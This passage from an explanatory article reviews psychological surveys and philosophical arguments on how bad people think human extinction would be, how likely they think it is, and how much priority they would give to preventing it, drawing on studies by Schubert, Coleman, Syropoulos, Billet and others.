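In a blog post about the results, Schubert wrote that the public's views on how bad extinction is may be "relatively unstable". Small changes in wording affect answers throughout psychology, but Schubert thought the effects might be especially large here because the questions are hard and most people have thought little about them. If so, neither the 23% in the British control group nor the 77% in the utopia group measures a settled opinion.

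Schubert found this partly encouraging, because if people care little about extinction out of pessimism about the future, information could change their minds, whereas a deep moral conviction would be harder to change. The evidence that people are pessimistic is mixed. Schubert mentioned a preliminary study in which participants expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, but participants in Study 1 gave an average rating of 4.48, where 4 meant about as good as the present and higher numbers meant better.

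Schubert and colleagues report that their five supplementary studies supported the main findings. No other team appears to have repeated the three-outcome task since 2019. Coleman and colleagues did not include it in their surveys, and in 2026 they recommended that future research compare the priority people give to preventing extinction with the priority they give to other catastrophic risks.

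## Surveys of how much people want humanity to continue

A person can think extinction would be worse than any other catastrophe and still want governments to put hunger or disease first, because extinction seems unlikely or because nobody seems to know how to prevent it. Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin therefore asked how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how much priority preventing it should get, in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. They released the results in 2024 as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. The University of Cambridge's repository lists the paper, under the same title, as accepted and peer-reviewed. A preprint of the same studies is titled *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*.

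### The 5% and 30% figures

Among the American participants, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%, but the median answer to how high the chance would have to be for prevention to be the highest priority was around 30%. Coleman and colleagues found that people wanted society to put far more resources into prevention but saw it as one important issue among several. In Schubert and colleagues' 2019 study, by contrast, the average participant rated prevention as more important to fund than other areas of government.

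The 5% figure may depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, Spencer Greenberg ran several online surveys in 2017 that asked about the next 50 years, and the median estimates ranged from 0.00001% to 1%. A constant risk of 5% per century is about 2.5% per 50 years, which is roughly 2.5 times Greenberg's highest median and 250,000 times his lowest. People probably don't have a specific estimate in mind before they are asked. The gap between 5% and 30% is more informative than either figure, since it suggests that the typical respondent sees extinction as a real danger but not yet the most urgent one.

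### What the threshold implies about future lives

Suppose people rank problems by the number of lives at stake multiplied by the chance of losing them. If they count only the eight billion people now alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or about 5 million a year for the rest of the century. A 30% chance amounts to about 32 million a year. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so they could reasonably rank it above extinction if the chance of extinction is 5%, but below it if the chance is 30%.

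Now add Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. Cancer would kill about 750 million people over the same 75 years, so extinction becomes the larger problem once

*p* × 10¹⁶ > 750 million,

where *p* is the chance of extinction. That happens at about one in 13 million. The public's 30% is some four million times higher. It is only about three times the 9% at which extinction overtakes cancer if future people don't count at all. Nobody has shown that respondents do sums like these, but their answers look much more like those of people who are thinking about the present population.

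Doubt that prevention works could explain some of this, since a 5% risk that nobody can reduce shouldn't be anyone's top priority. But the doubt would have to be extreme. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, reducing a 5% risk by even 1/600,000 of its size would save more lives in expectation than curing cancer. People who doubted prevention that much would also have little reason to want far more spent on it.

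Duties to people now alive are a more plausible explanation. Someone might accept that losing the future would be by far the worst outcome but still think a government should first help people who are already sick or hungry. Extinction would kill those people too, so this person could reasonably give preventing it a higher priority as it becomes more likely. Other respondents may expect humanity's future to be short or unhappy. Some may not multiply the probability of extinction by the size of the loss, and just feel that 5% is low and 30% is alarming.

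Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's judgments of relative importance by giving them reasons, but found the judgments "relatively fixed". By contrast, the 2019 reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. These results are compatible, because the reminder changed judgments of how bad an outcome is, and people's priorities also depend on many other things. But if people ranked extinction below other issues only because they had forgotten about future generations, the arguments should have changed their rankings more.

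### A longer future or a larger one

All of this treats the future as a number of lives. In their poster on the continuation of humanity, Coleman and colleagues tested whether people also have a continuation preference, a wish that humanity should last longer, over and above the number and happiness of the people who will live. They compared a long, narrow future with a short, wide one:

1 million people × 300,000 years = 300 billion person-years

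1 billion people × 300 years = 300 billion person-years

Participants preferred the longer of two futures, even though happiness was the same in both and each would contain four billion lives if everyone lived to 75. A totalist and an averagist should both be indifferent between them.

This is what a continuation preference predicts, but the longer future also had a thousand times fewer people alive at once. In the 2022 experiments, people preferred moderate population sizes, so some participants here may just have been avoiding a crowded world. Separating the two explanations is hard because, if the total is constant, a longer future always means fewer people alive at once. A study could put the billion people on a thousand planets, with a million on each. If participants still preferred 300,000 years, crowding would be a much weaker explanation.

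The wide future also ends with a billion people alive to go through it, compared with a million in the narrow one. Three hundred years is close enough that participants could think of their own descendants. The poster reported a first study, so its result is best treated as promising but preliminary.

### Reasons other than welfare

Coleman and colleagues planned a follow-up to test whether people prefer the longer future because knowing that humanity will continue gives their own lives more meaning. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had made a similar suggestion in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the people who live on after one's own death. Scheffler's main example is P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans can no longer reproduce. Nobody dies early, but people lose interest in many normal activities.

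Scheffler inferred from this that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. He reasoned that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, whereas people would regard the end of all future generations as a catastrophe.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that the inference is fallacious because the people in the novel face two losses together, their own deaths and the absence of anyone to come after them. Hiller compares them to someone crossing a desert without water but with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges, either of which is enough to survive on. Suppose having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having only one kind is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0. Losing the apples first lowers the value by 10, and then losing the oranges lowers it by 100, which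 makes the oranges look ten times as valuable. If the traveller lost the oranges first, the apples would look ten times as valuable instead.

People may be calm about their own deaths partly because others will carry on, and they might likewise be calm about having no successors if they could carry on themselves. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to ask people about a world where everyone now alive lives indefinitely and nobody new is born. Hiller suspects that many people, if not most, would choose that world over the current one, but says the question is empirical and urges philosophers to work on it with social scientists. Hiller also points out that James's characters hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, so self-interest explains some of the social breakdown in the novel.

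The 2019 sterilization version was close to Scheffler's scenario, and its results don't favour the bold conclusion, since most participants didn't find it uniquely bad for humanity to be left without successors. (They may not have stopped to imagine living in such a world, which is what the novel makes its readers do.)

Hiller's objection is weaker against the modest claim that people want humanity to outlast them. Hiller thinks that even this kind of concern for others might fade if we could live indefinitely. But people know they will die when they answer surveys and vote on budgets, and a continuation study measures the preferences they have under those conditions.

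The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that the right response to a valuable thing includes caring that it continues to exist. Admirers of a great painting, for example, want it to survive without wanting as many paintings as possible. Andreas Mogensen, one of Goodwin's co-authors on the 2022 paper, notes in his survey *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) that this view readily explains why people care about humanity continuing indefinitely but not about making the population as large as possible. The same pattern appears in the poster study.

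Frick's view would let someone who accepts the asymmetry oppose extinction for the sake of humanity itself. Mogensen doubts that it's so easy. Suppose a couple could have a child with wellbeing of +50 or a different child with wellbeing of +80. Anyone who thinks that adding happy people is neutral has to call both additions neutral, even though the second seems better. So "neutral" can't mean exactly as good as before. It needs a looser meaning, under which neutral additions can offset other goods. Since humanity can't survive without billions of new lives, adding those lives might offset the value of its survival too.

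Mogensen also asks whether humanity deserves this kind of protection. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a general bias towards keeping valuable things, applied it only to things that are valuable on the whole. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be "a special tragedy". Someone who wants to conserve valuable things may also value other species, which humans seriously threaten.

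Caring about human achievement isn't clearly a reason to prefer a longer history either. Mogensen finds it more plausible to judge achievements by their average level than by their total, and suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film career might have been greater overall if it had ended in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. By that standard, a human history of 300,000 years could be worse than one of 300 years if the best work came early.

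### How regard falls with distance in time

In *Caring for Present and Future Generations Alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young asked about individual people at different distances in the future, rather than humanity as a whole, as in the continuation study. They reanalysed one earlier dataset and ran five preregistered studies, with 4,032 participants in all. They focused on people who agree with longtermism, a philosophy that advocates equal consideration for present and future well-being. They classed participants as longtermists if they scored at least 75 out of 100 on a scale of longtermist beliefs for 1,000 years from now, and at least as high for more distant times. Across the six samples, 979 people (24%) qualified.

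In Study 1, 693 participants placed various people and things in circles of moral concern, from 0 (outside the moral boundary) to 3 (the inner circle). In Study 3B, 1,166 participants rated from 0 to 100 how obliged they felt to protect future people, even at some sacrifice today.

| Years from now | Moral concern: longtermists | Moral concern: everyone else | Obligation: longtermists | Obligation: everyone else |
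|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.69 | 1.37 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.94 | 78 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.68 | 72 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 1.35 | 0.59 | 69 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 65 | 20 |

The decline in the averages looks gentle, but at least 41% of the non-longtermists put a person living 100,000 years from now outside the moral boundary altogether, since their average score was 0.59 and the lowest score above 0 is 1. Most of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives may count for nothing to them, which would make a 30% threshold unsurprising. A score of 1 doesn't show whether the respondent values a distant life half as much as a present one or a millionth as much.

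Syropoulos and colleagues found that longtermists showed more moral concern than other participants for present people and nature as well as for the future, which bears on critics' worry that longtermism leads people to neglect the present. The difference in concern for present people and nature wasn't significant in Study 3A, and across all six studies it was about half as large as the difference for the future (0.37 against 0.77 standard deviations). Some of it may reflect response style, since people who give high ratings to everything would score high on both scales. The studies also didn't make anyone choose between present and future people, as setting priorities requires.

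### Expecting the world to end

People's hopes for humanity may also depend on how long they think it has left. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about such beliefs in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants, then gave it to 1,409 American adults in a preregistered study. About a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

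This can be consistent with a median estimate of 5% for extinction this century, because a third of a sample could be certain of extinction without changing the median. The end of the world also may not mean extinction. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, the beliefs that Billet and colleagues studied include what comes after the end and whether it will ultimately be good. The researchers also recruited for religious diversity, with Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the one-third figure may not hold for the whole country.

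Each participant then read about one type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that participants could support extreme responses, including martial law and spending a massive share of the national budget on the problem. People who thought the end was near were more willing than others to support such measures, while those who thought a divine power would cause the end were less willing. Those who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action, which the researchers found puzzling, according to Petrova.

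These findings are correlational, but they held when Billet and colleagues controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. They suggest another reason why how likely people think extinction is may not match how much priority they give to preventing it. Two people who both expect the world to end soon may disagree about whether anyone can or should stop it, depending on who they think is causing it.

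*The End of the World*, a project at the Oregon Research Institute, may provide nationally representative evidence. The US National Science Foundation is funding it from May 2025 to April 2028. The researchers plan surveys, experiments with different risk messages, focus groups and interviews. One planned question is how much people think society should do about extinction when the same effort could go to basic needs or less catastrophic hazards. The researchers acknowledge that some people may be indifferent to extinction or even welcome it. The institute has not announced any findings on the project's page.
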